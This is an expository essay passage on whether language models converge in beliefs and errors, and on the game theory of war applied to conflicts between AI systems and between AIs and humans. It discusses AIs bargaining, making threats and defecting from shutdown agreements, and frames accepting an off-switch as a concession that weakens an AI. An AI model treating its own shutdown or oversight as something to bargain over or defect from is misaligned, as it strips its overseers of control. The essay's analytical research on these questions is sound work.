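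Gröger and colleagues concluded that models come to agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement extends beyond neighbours. The paper compared the shortest set of links that connects all the items on each map. More capable models agreed more about which links belonged to it, even after the same correction. When the links also had to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened.

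A larger collection of items is a harder test of whether vision and language models agree on nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any vehicle. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, and the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The tendency for more capable language models to score higher had already disappeared at one million. Recent language models also did not continue the original trend when Koepke and colleagues judged their ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

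The same experiments found much more agreement between models trained on the same kind of data. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models descriptions of pictures and compared how each model ranked the similarities between pictures in the same category. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even between models from different families. Two language models are therefore likely to have very similar representations, at least for descriptions of everyday objects.

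Two models can represent concepts in similar ways and still assign different probabilities to the same event. Both might place "coup" close to "martial law" and far from "harvest", while one gives a 5% probability to a coup in a particular country next year and the other gives 30%.

### The same wrong answers

Shared wrong answers are better evidence that models resemble each other than shared correct answers, since any two accurate models will mostly agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%.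 More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy and uses the models' probabilities. Their measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

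Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies would pick the same option if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on ten-option questions would agree by chance with probability 0.64 + 0.04/9, or about 0.644. If they actually agree with probability 0.75, the measure is (0.75 − 0.644)/(1 − 0.644), or about 0.30.

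Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend doesn't arise just because accurate models fail only on the hardest questions and make the same mistakes there.

Both studies assume that independent models would spread their errors evenly across the wrong options, which makes agreement by chance look rarer than it is. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one gets 70% of all wrong answers while the others get 15% each. When two independent models are both wrong, they will choose the same option 53.5% of the time rather than 33%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter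 baseline, which it estimates for each pair from the answers of all the other models.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. A search for a flaw that only two models share should subtract whatever leads every model to the same option, but a measure of whether models agree should include it, because an error that every model makes is a form of agreement.

Models sometimes agree almost unanimously on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. Mistakes in the answer key could explain a few such cases, but probably not the general pattern. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172. If each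 model had independently been wrong on a fifth of the questions, we would expect about five such cases.

Models can agree on a wrong answer, much as Berk's reasoners settle on the least bad of their false hypotheses. Shared errors also limit how far one model can check another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

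### Similar answers to open questions

Some studies have looked for agreement on requests that have no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They used another network to turn each response into a list of numbers and compared the lists. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

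Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to that comparison because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. They selected pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average Jiang and colleagues reported between models. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still showed some excess similarity, scoring above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

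Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from three developers for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But they think the published evidence does not settle whether models are converging, partly because nobody has collected human answers to the same requests for comparison.

Whether models are becoming more alike also depends on what one measures. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts, using 25 measures of content and style. They scaled each measure so that 1 means two models' answers differ no more than one model's answers do when it is asked twice, and 0 means they differ as much as randomly chosen responses. Overall meaning scored 0.905, the content of individual sentences 0.805, and overlap in wording 0.34.

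Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026. Each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, and different models' answers moved further apart on 14 of 21. But different models' answers converged in overall meaning, which is consistent with an earlier study by Patel and colleagues that measured only meaning. Meaning matters more than wording or layout for agreement about facts, but a shared tendency to use river metaphors is weak evidence that two models would agree on claims that can be true or false.

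### How far apart forecasts are

Forecasting questions come closest to what the merging theorems describe, because they ask for probabilities and have outcomes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro give probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise".

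The correlation between errors makes the forecasts look closer than they are, because both errors include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the facts, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the questions resolve yes. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.04, so each error has a variance of 0.29. The errors share only the outcome, so their correlation is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86.

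The gap between the forecasts can be calculated from Spiro's other figures. When we subtract one model's error from another's, the outcome cancels and only the difference between their forecasts remains. If B is a model's average squared error, b its average error, s the standard deviation of its errors, and r the correlation between two models' errors, then

average squared gap = B₁ + B₂ − 2(r s₁ s₂ + b₁ b₂), where s² = B − b².

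The table gives the square root of this, a typical gap between two forecasts of the same event. The last column leaves out 154 questions that all three models got right with near certainty, which Spiro took as a sign that the models had seen the outcome in training.

| Pair | Correlation of errors | Typical gap, all questions | Typical gap, without likely leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
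| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

A gap of 0.29 is the difference between thinking an event slightly unlikely (0.40) and fairly likely (0.69). So these models disagreed a good deal about individual events, even though all three overestimated the probability of yes by 7 to 14 points on average. Their average squared errors were 0.16 to 0.18, about twice the 0.084 of Metaculus's human forecasters. The models date from 2024, and more accurate successors may agree more.

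### Differences that training leaves behind

Models can also read the same document differently. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared how models from seven providers scored the same companies' calls on thirteen measures. If the models disagreed because the companies had been ambiguous, we would expect investors and analysts to disagree more after the calls that divided the models more. The study found no such relationship for any of five outcomes, including the spread of analysts' forecasts and trading volume. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the models themselves. Two such models could see the same evidence and still differ about what it meant, as the two analysts did about the weapons programme.

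Models also differ according to their developer's location and politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked a range of models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and analysed the moral judgements in the answers. The judgements differed between models from different regions. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at international users differed from those aimed at domestic ones.

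The same model also judged people differently depending on the language of the prompt, so in some respects a model may disagree with itself as it does with another company's model. More data may not remove such differences, because observations cannot settle whether a politician is admirable.

Different training cutoffs cause a simpler kind of disagreement. If one model's corpus ends in March and another's in December, only the second will know who won an election in June. Spiro's likely leaks show how much this can matter, since a model that has read the outcome can recall it instead of forecasting it. This gap should mostly close once the first model reads the news, unlike a difference in how two models interpret what they read.

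### Shared text or shared ability

Models might agree because capable learners find the same truths, or because they trained on the same text. Their training data overlaps heavily. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and that GPT, Llama and PaLM also trained on Wikipedia and collections of books.

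Training on more data increases both a model's ability and this overlap. If two developers each use a random tenth of the available text, about a tenth of each corpus will also be in the other, and if each uses nine tenths, the overlap will be about nine tenths. More capable models have usually trained on more data, so a trend towards agreement among them can't distinguish between the two explanations.

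Models also learn from one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that text written by models may have contaminated other models' corpora. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude distillation (training one model on another's outputs), but this does not exclude distillation between developers.

Architecture and post-training also affect how often models make the same mistakes. On Kim and colleagues' larger leaderboard, two models with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and two models from the same company about 7 points more often. These effects are small compared with the gap between the average of 42% and the chance level of 13%. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards shared mistakes was stronger in instruction-tuned models, and that using a different architecture,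 Mamba, might not be enough to make models more diverse.

Shared errors are hard to explain as convergence on the truth, but they do not prove that the models were trained on the same false statement. People who write multiple-choice tests often choose wrong options that careless reasoning would produce, so two models might make the same mistake without having any text in common. Models may also pick up some shared errors from the people who wrote their training text. Spiro compared the models' average errors in five subject areas with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release and found a correlation of 0.87, but five data points are weak evidence.

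To isolate the effect of the corpus, researchers have to train two models that are alike in everything else. *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction* (2026) describes such an experiment with small language models that fill in hidden words. The two models in each pair started with the same random parameters and had the same number of training updates. The same words were hidden in the same order, so the models differed only in the samples of text they learned from. The experimenters then compared the probabilities the two models gave for the same hidden words.

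Larger corpora reduced the disagreement more sharply than they did in a simple method based on counting words in context, where disagreement fell by between 5% and 39%. But longer training increased disagreement in all nine conditions. One likely reason is that a model trained for longer learns the peculiarities of its own sample as well as the patterns both samples share.

The models trained on news agreed most closely, but their predictions were only 1.21% better, by squared error, than those of a method that uses only each word's overall frequency. Two models that have learned little beyond word frequencies will agree for that reason alone, so agreement between models is more informative when their accuracy is also known.

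The models were small, and the two corpora in each pair were samples of the same kind of text. The experiment therefore supports the idea that more data from one source brings models together, as Eaton and colleagues' bounds would lead us to expect. It doesn't show whether a model trained on Chinese newspapers would converge with one trained on English scientific papers.

Some evidence from computer vision does involve different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi with networks trained on two photograph collections, ImageNet and Places-365. Lenc and Vedaldi connected part of one network to part of another through a simple trained layer, and the combined network still performed well. The networks' early layers were more interchangeable than their later ones. Different data can therefore produce compatible internal structures, though the connecting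 layer had to be trained to translate between them.

Comparisons between commercial models cannot show how much of their agreement comes from shared data, because the models differ in corpus, architecture and post-training at once. A stronger test would be to train large models of identical design on separate corpora and track the gap between their forecasts as each corpus grew. If the gap on questions that neither corpus covers shrank as quickly as it does for models trained on overlapping corpora, that would be good evidence that capable learners agree even when they are not trained on the same data.

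### When there is little to learn from

The corpora contain far more evidence on some questions than on others. The sceptic's and the optimist's forecasts differ by 0.78 before any tosses, 0.58 after three and 0.007 after a thousand. Similarly, two language models trained on millions of sentences about the boiling point of water will agree on it however different their starting points. For an event with three precedents, most of their disagreement will depend on how each generalises from other subjects.

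Metaculus's questions lie between these extremes. Each asks about a particular event that has not happened before, but most concern subjects with a long public record, such as elections and economic figures. The typical gaps of 0.25 to 0.29 between Spiro's models therefore arose on questions with plenty of related evidence. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that models' forecasting ability depends on the kind of question, so an average over one set of questions may not carry over to another. The gaps could well be larger for events without close precedents.

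The differences between models could also be small because, where few people have written about a possible event, two corpora may contain the same handful of articles and both models may repeat the articles' conclusion. If a hundred articles repeat one expert's estimate of 10%, ten models might all answer 10%, and their agreement would be little more informative than that one estimate. On familiar subjects, new outcomes expose shared mistakes, but for an event that has never happened there are no outcomes to check the models' answer against.

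## 1995–2026: From agreed beliefs to avoided war

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, why leaders who weigh the risks and costs of war sometimes fight anyway, when some peaceful division would usually suit both sides better. His bargaining model can be used to calculate how far the two sides can disagree about their chances of winning before no such division exists.

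### How much disagreement a deal can survive

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and the fighting costs them c_A and c_B. A puts its own chance of winning at a, and B puts A's chance at b. A expects to gain a − c_A from war, so it will accept any share at least that large. B expects 1 − b − c_B, so it will let A have any share up to b + c_B. The bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, lies between these two figures. A deal exists if

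a − b ≤ c_A + c_B.

Suppose each side's costs of war equal 0.05 of the disputed prize. If both think A would win with probability 0.6, A will accept 0.55 and B will concede up to 0.65. If A thinks its chance is 0.6 but B thinks A's chance is 0.4, A demands at least 0.55 and B offers at most 0.45, so they fight.

Disagreement does this damage only when the two sides are optimistic about their own chances. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.4 and B puts A's chance at 0.6, each is pessimistic about itself, and both would accept any share for A between 0.35 and 0.65. That range is three times as wide as it would be if they agreed.

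The condition is much weaker than strong merging. It concerns one event, the outcome of the war, and it allows a disagreement as large as the combined costs. Suppose A is certain that it would win 52% of engagements and B is certain that A would win 48%. Their opinions over an endless series of engagements are mutually singular and never come any closer, yet they can settle easily.

The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree about their chances while a deal is still possible. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a version in which war destroys a fraction d of the prize. A deal is then possible when a − b ≤ d/(1 − d), so if war would destroy 20% of the prize, the two estimates can be 0.25 apart.

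### Evidence has to come in time

Suppose two rivals, A and B, start with the priors of the optimist and the sceptic who watched a coin. A's prior is eight wins and one loss for A, and B's is one win and eight losses. They hold trial engagements whose results both see, and A would have the same chance of winning a war as of winning one more engagement. After n trials, their estimates of that chance differ by 7/(n + 9).

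| Combined cost of war | Shared trials needed before a deal exists |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 61 |
| 0.02 | 341 |

If the combined cost of war is 0.1 and A wins 30 of the 61 trials, A estimates its chance of winning at 0.543, while B estimates A's chance at 0.443. Only one deal is then acceptable to both, and it gives A a share of 0.493. If A's true chance were 0.65, it would take about 3,400 trials to reduce the distance between their forecasts of the whole future to 0.1.

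Approximate agreement is therefore enough to avoid war, but the rivals must reach it before they fight. If the trials are real battles and each costs a fiftieth as much as the war, 61 of them cost more than the war. Fey and Ramsay write in *Mutual Optimism and War* that some scholars think wars end in a similar way, with the two sides fighting until their estimates of the outcome converge and then settling.

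Evidence can also eliminate a deal that both sides would have accepted. The two agents described earlier considered only false biases for a fair coin. As they watched it, A's forecast of heads rose from 0.45 to 0.6 and B's fell from 0.55 to 0.4. If heads means that A wins an engagement, and fighting has combined costs of 0.1, any share for A between 0.40 and 0.60 would have suited both before the first trial. Afterwards no share does, and further trials never change that, so the two should have settled before looking at the evidence.

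### Can both sides be rationally optimistic?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey popularised the idea that wars come from mutual optimism, in which each side expects to do better in a war than its opponent thinks it will. Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that mutual optimism cannot by itself explain a war between rational opponents with a common prior.

They begin with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. A naive Alice plays with a 4, 5 or 6, since she would expect to gain against a random roll. But Bob will reason the same way, so if he agrees to play he has at least a 4, and Alice's 4 cannot win. Once both refuse to play with a 4, a 5 cannot win either. That leaves only 6s, which tie, and a tie costs both players the fee. So nobody plays, whatever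 they roll.

Fey and Ramsay's theorem generalises this. It assumes that the sides have a common prior, that both know when a war is starting, and that either side can choose a settlement instead. The terms of the settlement may depend on the facts but not on how the sides behaved in the crisis. Under these conditions, war never happens in equilibrium.

The proof uses the same kind of averaging as Aumann's theorem. Let W be the set of situations in which war breaks out. Since both sides know when that happens, W is made up of whole groups of situations that A cannot tell apart, and also of whole groups that B cannot tell apart. In each of A's groups, A must expect at least as much from war as from settling, or it would settle. Averaging over the groups gives

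A's chance of winning, given W ≥ A's settlement share, given W + A's expected costs.

The same holds for B. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 on the left, because the chances of winning add up to 1. The settlement shares also add up to 1, so the right side is 1 plus the costs, which is impossible.

Fey and Ramsay extend the result to leaders who overlook information or ignore unpleasant news, provided they never rule out the true situation and their information has a certain nested structure. The result does not hold for arbitrary differences in priors, because the last step of the proof requires both sides to use the same probabilities. In 2004 Smith and Stam published a model of rivals with different priors in which war is one possible outcome. If A's prior gives A a 0.6 chance of winning and B's prior gives A a 0.4 chance, A already expects B to be willing to fight, so A learns nothing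 when B proves willing.

Fey and Ramsay show that any such model is strategically equivalent to one in which the sides share a prior but process information imperfectly. They prefer the shared-prior description because the original leaves the disagreement unexplained.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, replied that Fey and Ramsay's assumptions are implausible, and that enough optimism does lead to war if either of two assumptions is dropped. The first lets a country impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. The second, Slantchev and Tarar point out, stops the terms of peace from depending on what the sides do in the crisis, which rules out most of what happens in a negotiation.

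They favour models with a trade-off between risk and return. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one, and only B knows which it is. War again costs each side 0.05, so a weak B will concede up to 0.85 and a strong B only 0.35. If A makes one final demand, both types will accept 0.35. Demanding 0.85 gives A more on average whenever A thinks the chance that B is weak is above one in six. At even odds, A demands 0.85, expects 0.55 on average, and ends up in a war half the time.

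Both sides here are rational and share a prior. Fey and Ramsay had already discussed a similar model. They answered that when a strong B refuses, A realises that B is strong and would happily take 0.35, but the rules of the model don't let it ask again. So only one side is optimistic when war begins. This is partly a dispute about what "mutual optimism" means. Fey and Ramsay are right that a telephone call would prevent the war, but whether a real crisis leaves time for the call is an empirical question. Either way, a common prior isn't enough for peace if one side commits to a demand before learning how strong the other is.

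### The argument that superintelligences won't fight

The case for peace among very capable agents appears in compact form in the comments on *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a June 2017 post on LessWrong, a forum for debate about rationality and AI. The post is about how an AI could trust a successor it builds. One commenter asserted that "sufficiently rational agents will never go to war", on the grounds that war happens only when the sides have different beliefs about its outcome. The thread contains three arguments for this claim.

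The most direct argument that AIs would avoid war is that they will share all their information and eventually agree on every question of fact. Another participant objected that Aumann's theorem also needs identical priors. The reply, which is the second argument, was that an agent's priors can be redescribed as part of its values. The third argument is that two AIs that still want to fight can stage a much smaller contest, such as a war in 1% of the universe or a simulated war, and bind themselves to accept the result.

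The redescription works because an agent's choices depend only on the products of its probabilities and its values. If we replace the agent's probability P(w) for each possible world w with another probability Q(w), and multiply the value of everything in that world by P(w)/Q(w), the products are unchanged and the agent makes the same choices. For example, an agent that gives heads a 90% chance behaves like one that thinks the coin is fair but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads as about what happens if it lands tails.

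This redescription can't create a fixed division that both sides would accept where none existed, because it changes nobody's choices. If A thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning and B thinks A's chance is 0.4, A still holds out for at least 0.55 and B still offers at most 0.45. But the redescription does suggest a different kind of deal. If we treat both as giving each side an even chance of winning, A cares 1.2 times as much about what it gets in worlds where it would have won the war and 0.8 times as much about what it gets in the others, and B's weights are the reverse. So they should agree that whoever would have won takes everything. Each side values that deal at 0.6, which is better than the 0.55 it expects from fighting.

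If one side gives some world a probability of zero, it places no value on what happens there, so the participant proposed giving the other side everything in that world. Both sides would accept this in advance. But an agent certain of victory would agree to give up everything if it lost, and would then have every reason to break the agreement if it did lose.

### Peace without agreement

To carry out the deal, A and B have to find out who would have won the war, and a small contest lets them do so without fighting it. If the contest costs 1% as much as the war, each side expects nearly 0.6 from it, because each thinks it will probably win. Drawing lots at even odds would not work, since each would expect only 0.5.

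The contest also doesn't have to match the war perfectly. Each side only has to think its chance of winning the contest is no more than about 0.05 below its chance of winning the war. So two agents whose beliefs never converge, including the pair stuck at 0.6 and 0.4, can still avoid a war.

They need a way to keep the promise. Suppose A loses, and the loss lowers its estimate of its chance of winning a full war from 0.6 to 0.5. Honouring the bargain would then give A nothing, while fighting would give it 0.45. A division based on agreed odds is much easier to keep because each side already has at least as much as it expects from war, so neither gains by breaking the deal while the balance of power stays the same. Convergence of beliefs and the ability to make binding promises are therefore partial substitutes.

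Two rivals could use simulated contests simply as evidence, running 61 engagements and then negotiating, without binding themselves to anything. This depends on their opinions merging, and it fails for agents whose model classes are wrong.

The participant who defended the claim accepted that agents must be able to precommit, but counted this ability as part of being "sufficiently rational". Much of the question is then whether real systems will be rational in that sense. One scheme in the thread for achieving this is for the two AIs to design a joint successor, build it where both can watch, transfer all their resources to it in small steps, and shut down. The small steps limit what either AI can gain by cheating at any one of them. A sceptic in the thread answered that an AI able to prove its good faith would also be able to fake the proof, and that the final shutdown is an obvious moment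 to defect.

### Agreement without peace

Agents who agree about a war may still fight if they cannot rely on each other's promises. One of Clifton's examples is a rising power that cannot promise to stay as it is. Suppose the prize yields 1 a year for ten years, and a war in the first year would settle who gets all of it. The rising power, A, would win a war in the first year with probability 0.5, and a war in any later year with probability 0.9. Each side's cost of fighting is 5% of whatever is still at stake.

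B expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5, or 4.5, from a war now. If it waits, it can get at most all of the first year's yield, which is 1, and then at most 1.35 over the remaining nine years from a much stronger A. The total is 2.35, so B attacks. Both sides know and agree on every number in this calculation. A would like to promise B a generous share later, but nothing would force A to keep the promise once it is strong.

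Goldstein thinks this problem is especially acute between AI systems and humans, because AI capabilities may grow quickly and in jumps. Some of the things they would bargain over also shift power. Accepting an off-switch weakens an AI, and allowing an AI to improve itself weakens humans, so compromises on these points tend to be unstable.

Agents who agree about the odds and costs of a war can still fight over how to divide what peace would save. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.5 and that war would cost each side 0.05. Each can commit itself in advance to a firm demand of 0.54 or a modest one of 0.46. If both are modest, they split evenly. If only one is firm, each gets what it demanded. If both are firm, they go to war, which is worth 0.45 to each. A firm demand is therefore the better choice for an agent that thinks the other is more than 20% likely to be modest. If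 both think so, they fight because each misjudged the other's commitment. Clifton notes that better ways of making promises don't remove this danger, since agents may have to commit themselves before they know what others have done. Agents might reduce it by agreeing on a fallback procedure for cases where their commitments conflict.

Different priors cause a similar failure with threats. Suppose a threatener demands something worth 10 and may or may not have bound itself to do damage worth 100 if refused. The target gives in if it thinks the threat is more than 10% likely to be binding. The threatener binds itself because it assumes the target puts the chance at 30%, but the target puts it at 5% and refuses. The threatener then does damage that neither side wanted. With a common prior, the threatener would have known what the target would do and would not have bound itself. Developers could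 lower this risk by agreeing beforehand on how their systems turn shared evidence into probabilities, even if they agree on nothing else about the systems. Averaging the probabilities the systems report would not work, because the target would gain by understating its own.

AI might also help with commitment. Courts enforce contracts within a state, but rival states have never had an enforcer they trusted with their weapons. An AI system that both sides had helped to build and inspect might fill that role, and it would only need to be reliable enough to improve on the alternative. But inspecting a system's parameters does not reveal how it will behave, and either side might sabotage it during training. A state that expects to fall behind within months may also go to war before anyone knows whether the system is reliable.

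### Who shares the data?

Unlike Blackwell and Dubins's reasoners, rivals choose what to show each other. In the LessWrong thread, a participant who knew Fearon's work objected that when war is a real possibility, agents gain by exaggerating their power or resolve, so they have reason to keep the facts secret.

Agents sometimes reveal their strength because silence would make them look weak. If military strength comes in ten grades and each side can prove its grade, an agent with grade ten will prove it, because otherwise the other side would take it for an average one. Silence then implies nine or lower, so agents with grade nine prove theirs too, and so on down the scale. Clifton cites this "unraveling" argument and explains that it stops working when the proof would give away the strength itself, as when an army's advantage is a secret weapon that an enemy could counter once it knew about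 it.

The remedy is conditional disclosure, in which B first commits to a share that depends on what it learns and to making no other use of the information. Clifton suggests that AI systems could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. Agents that can disclose information this way and bind themselves always have some peaceful equilibrium available. This solution again depends on commitment, without which a rational agent may withhold the data that would make opinions merge.

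Clifton gives several reasons why capable systems might still lack these tools when they need them. Designing a more transparent successor takes time, and an AI that stops to do it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect an opponent or redesign themselves. Among far more complex agents, one might be able to learn how willing another is to fight only by running a simulation that takes a lot of computation. Partial progress could even do harm, since an agent whose threats become more credible may make more of them.

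An agent such as a state may also not be a single decision-maker. The same objector pointed out that those who choose war may take the gains and leave the costs to others. If the deciders on each side bear a tenth of the costs, the largest disagreement that still allows a deal drops from 0.1 to 0.01, and the optimist and the sceptic need 691 shared trials instead of 61 to get that close.

### Humans against AI systems

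Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them. No such war has been fought, so there is no record to learn from. Benchmark scores can't be converted into a probability of winning, weapons that work on people may do nothing to software, and AI systems often behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. Goldstein accepts that this shows only that the outcome is hard to predict, and that both sides could face the same difficulty and reach similar estimates.

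Whether the two sides go on to disagree depends on differences between them. They may analyse the same data by different methods. Humans may also be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever be a real opponent. A side that is sure of winning will settle only if the other side puts its own chance at no more than the combined costs, which is 10% in the running example.

Similar doubts apply to two AI systems. The forecasts Spiro collected imply that GPT-4o's and Gemini's probabilities for the same event typically differ by about 0.29. If two rivals' estimates of a war's outcome differed by that much, with gaps spread along a bell curve around zero, no deal would exist in more than a third of disputes when the combined cost of fighting was 0.1, and in about 4% when it was 0.5. These figures are only a rough guide, because Spiro's questions concerned ordinary public events.

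### What language models expect when they compete

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured mutual optimism directly. They held 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on six policy motions. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning. They repeated the experiment with models debating copies of themselves, and again after telling the models that their chance was exactly 50%.

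If each side puts its own chance of winning at a, the gap between them in Fearon's sense is 2a − 1. The last column gives this gap for the average final estimate. For a deal to exist, the combined cost of war must be at least that large.

| Opponent | Average estimate, first speech | Average estimate, last speech | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 0.67 |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% | 0.50 |
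| A copy, after being told the chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0.14 |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both ended by putting their own chance of winning above 75%. Each model wrote its speech before seeing its opponent's for that round, so the two had slightly different information. That can't explain their overconfidence, because accurate estimates by two opponents would still average 50% over many debates. The models' estimates also moved further apart with each round, even as the transcript they shared grew longer. The same thing happened when identical copies debated each other, so a common starting point did not prevent it.

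Human college debaters are about as overconfident on average, with a mean estimate of 65% in a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite. Prasad and Nguyen found no link among the ten models between overconfidence and size, benchmark performance or training to reason. Much stronger models have appeared since, and this experiment can't show whether they share the bias. The last row of the table suggests that one true statement about the odds removes most of the initial overconfidence, but not the upward drift.

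*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related problem in later experiments on open models. The models' confidence in four mutually exclusive answers should have added up to 100%. It added up to between about 198% and 315% when the experimenters presented each answer as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they presented it as the user's. A model that represents one side in a dispute might be similarly overconfident in that side's claims.

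Exchanging opinions helps only if the stated probabilities carry information. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), between 78.5% and 95.6% of the models' confidence scores were exactly 100. Debate also narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. When Qwen checked its work alone on one set of hard questions, its confidence was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. After a debate, the gap was 1.4 points.

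*CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models debate questions about cause and effect. Models did not become less confident after defending their answers against criticism, and they gave way more often to more confident opponents, which would reward bluffing if the models were rivals. The debates corrected 577 wrong first answers that models had given with more than 90% confidence. However, those questions had correct answers, and neither model gained by misleading the other.

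Strategy games resemble war more closely, but their rules determine much of the result. In *Age of LLM* (2026), models accepted one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefire proposals. A win earned three points and an agreed peace earned each player one, so peace was worth less in total than victory. If a loss earns nothing, a player should refuse peace whenever its chance of winning is above one third, and in a game that someone must win, at least one player always has a chance that high. So the refusals don't show that the models misjudged their chances. The one model that accepted peace faced a nuclear threat that it found credible and could not answer in time.

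*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) ran 320 games with four models. War broke out in 65% of the basic games and in 42.5% of the games in which the models could communicate. Every game with a known length of ten periods ended in war, probably because a known end removes the threat of later retaliation. Without that threat, the models could no longer rely on each other's restraint, whatever they believed about who would win.
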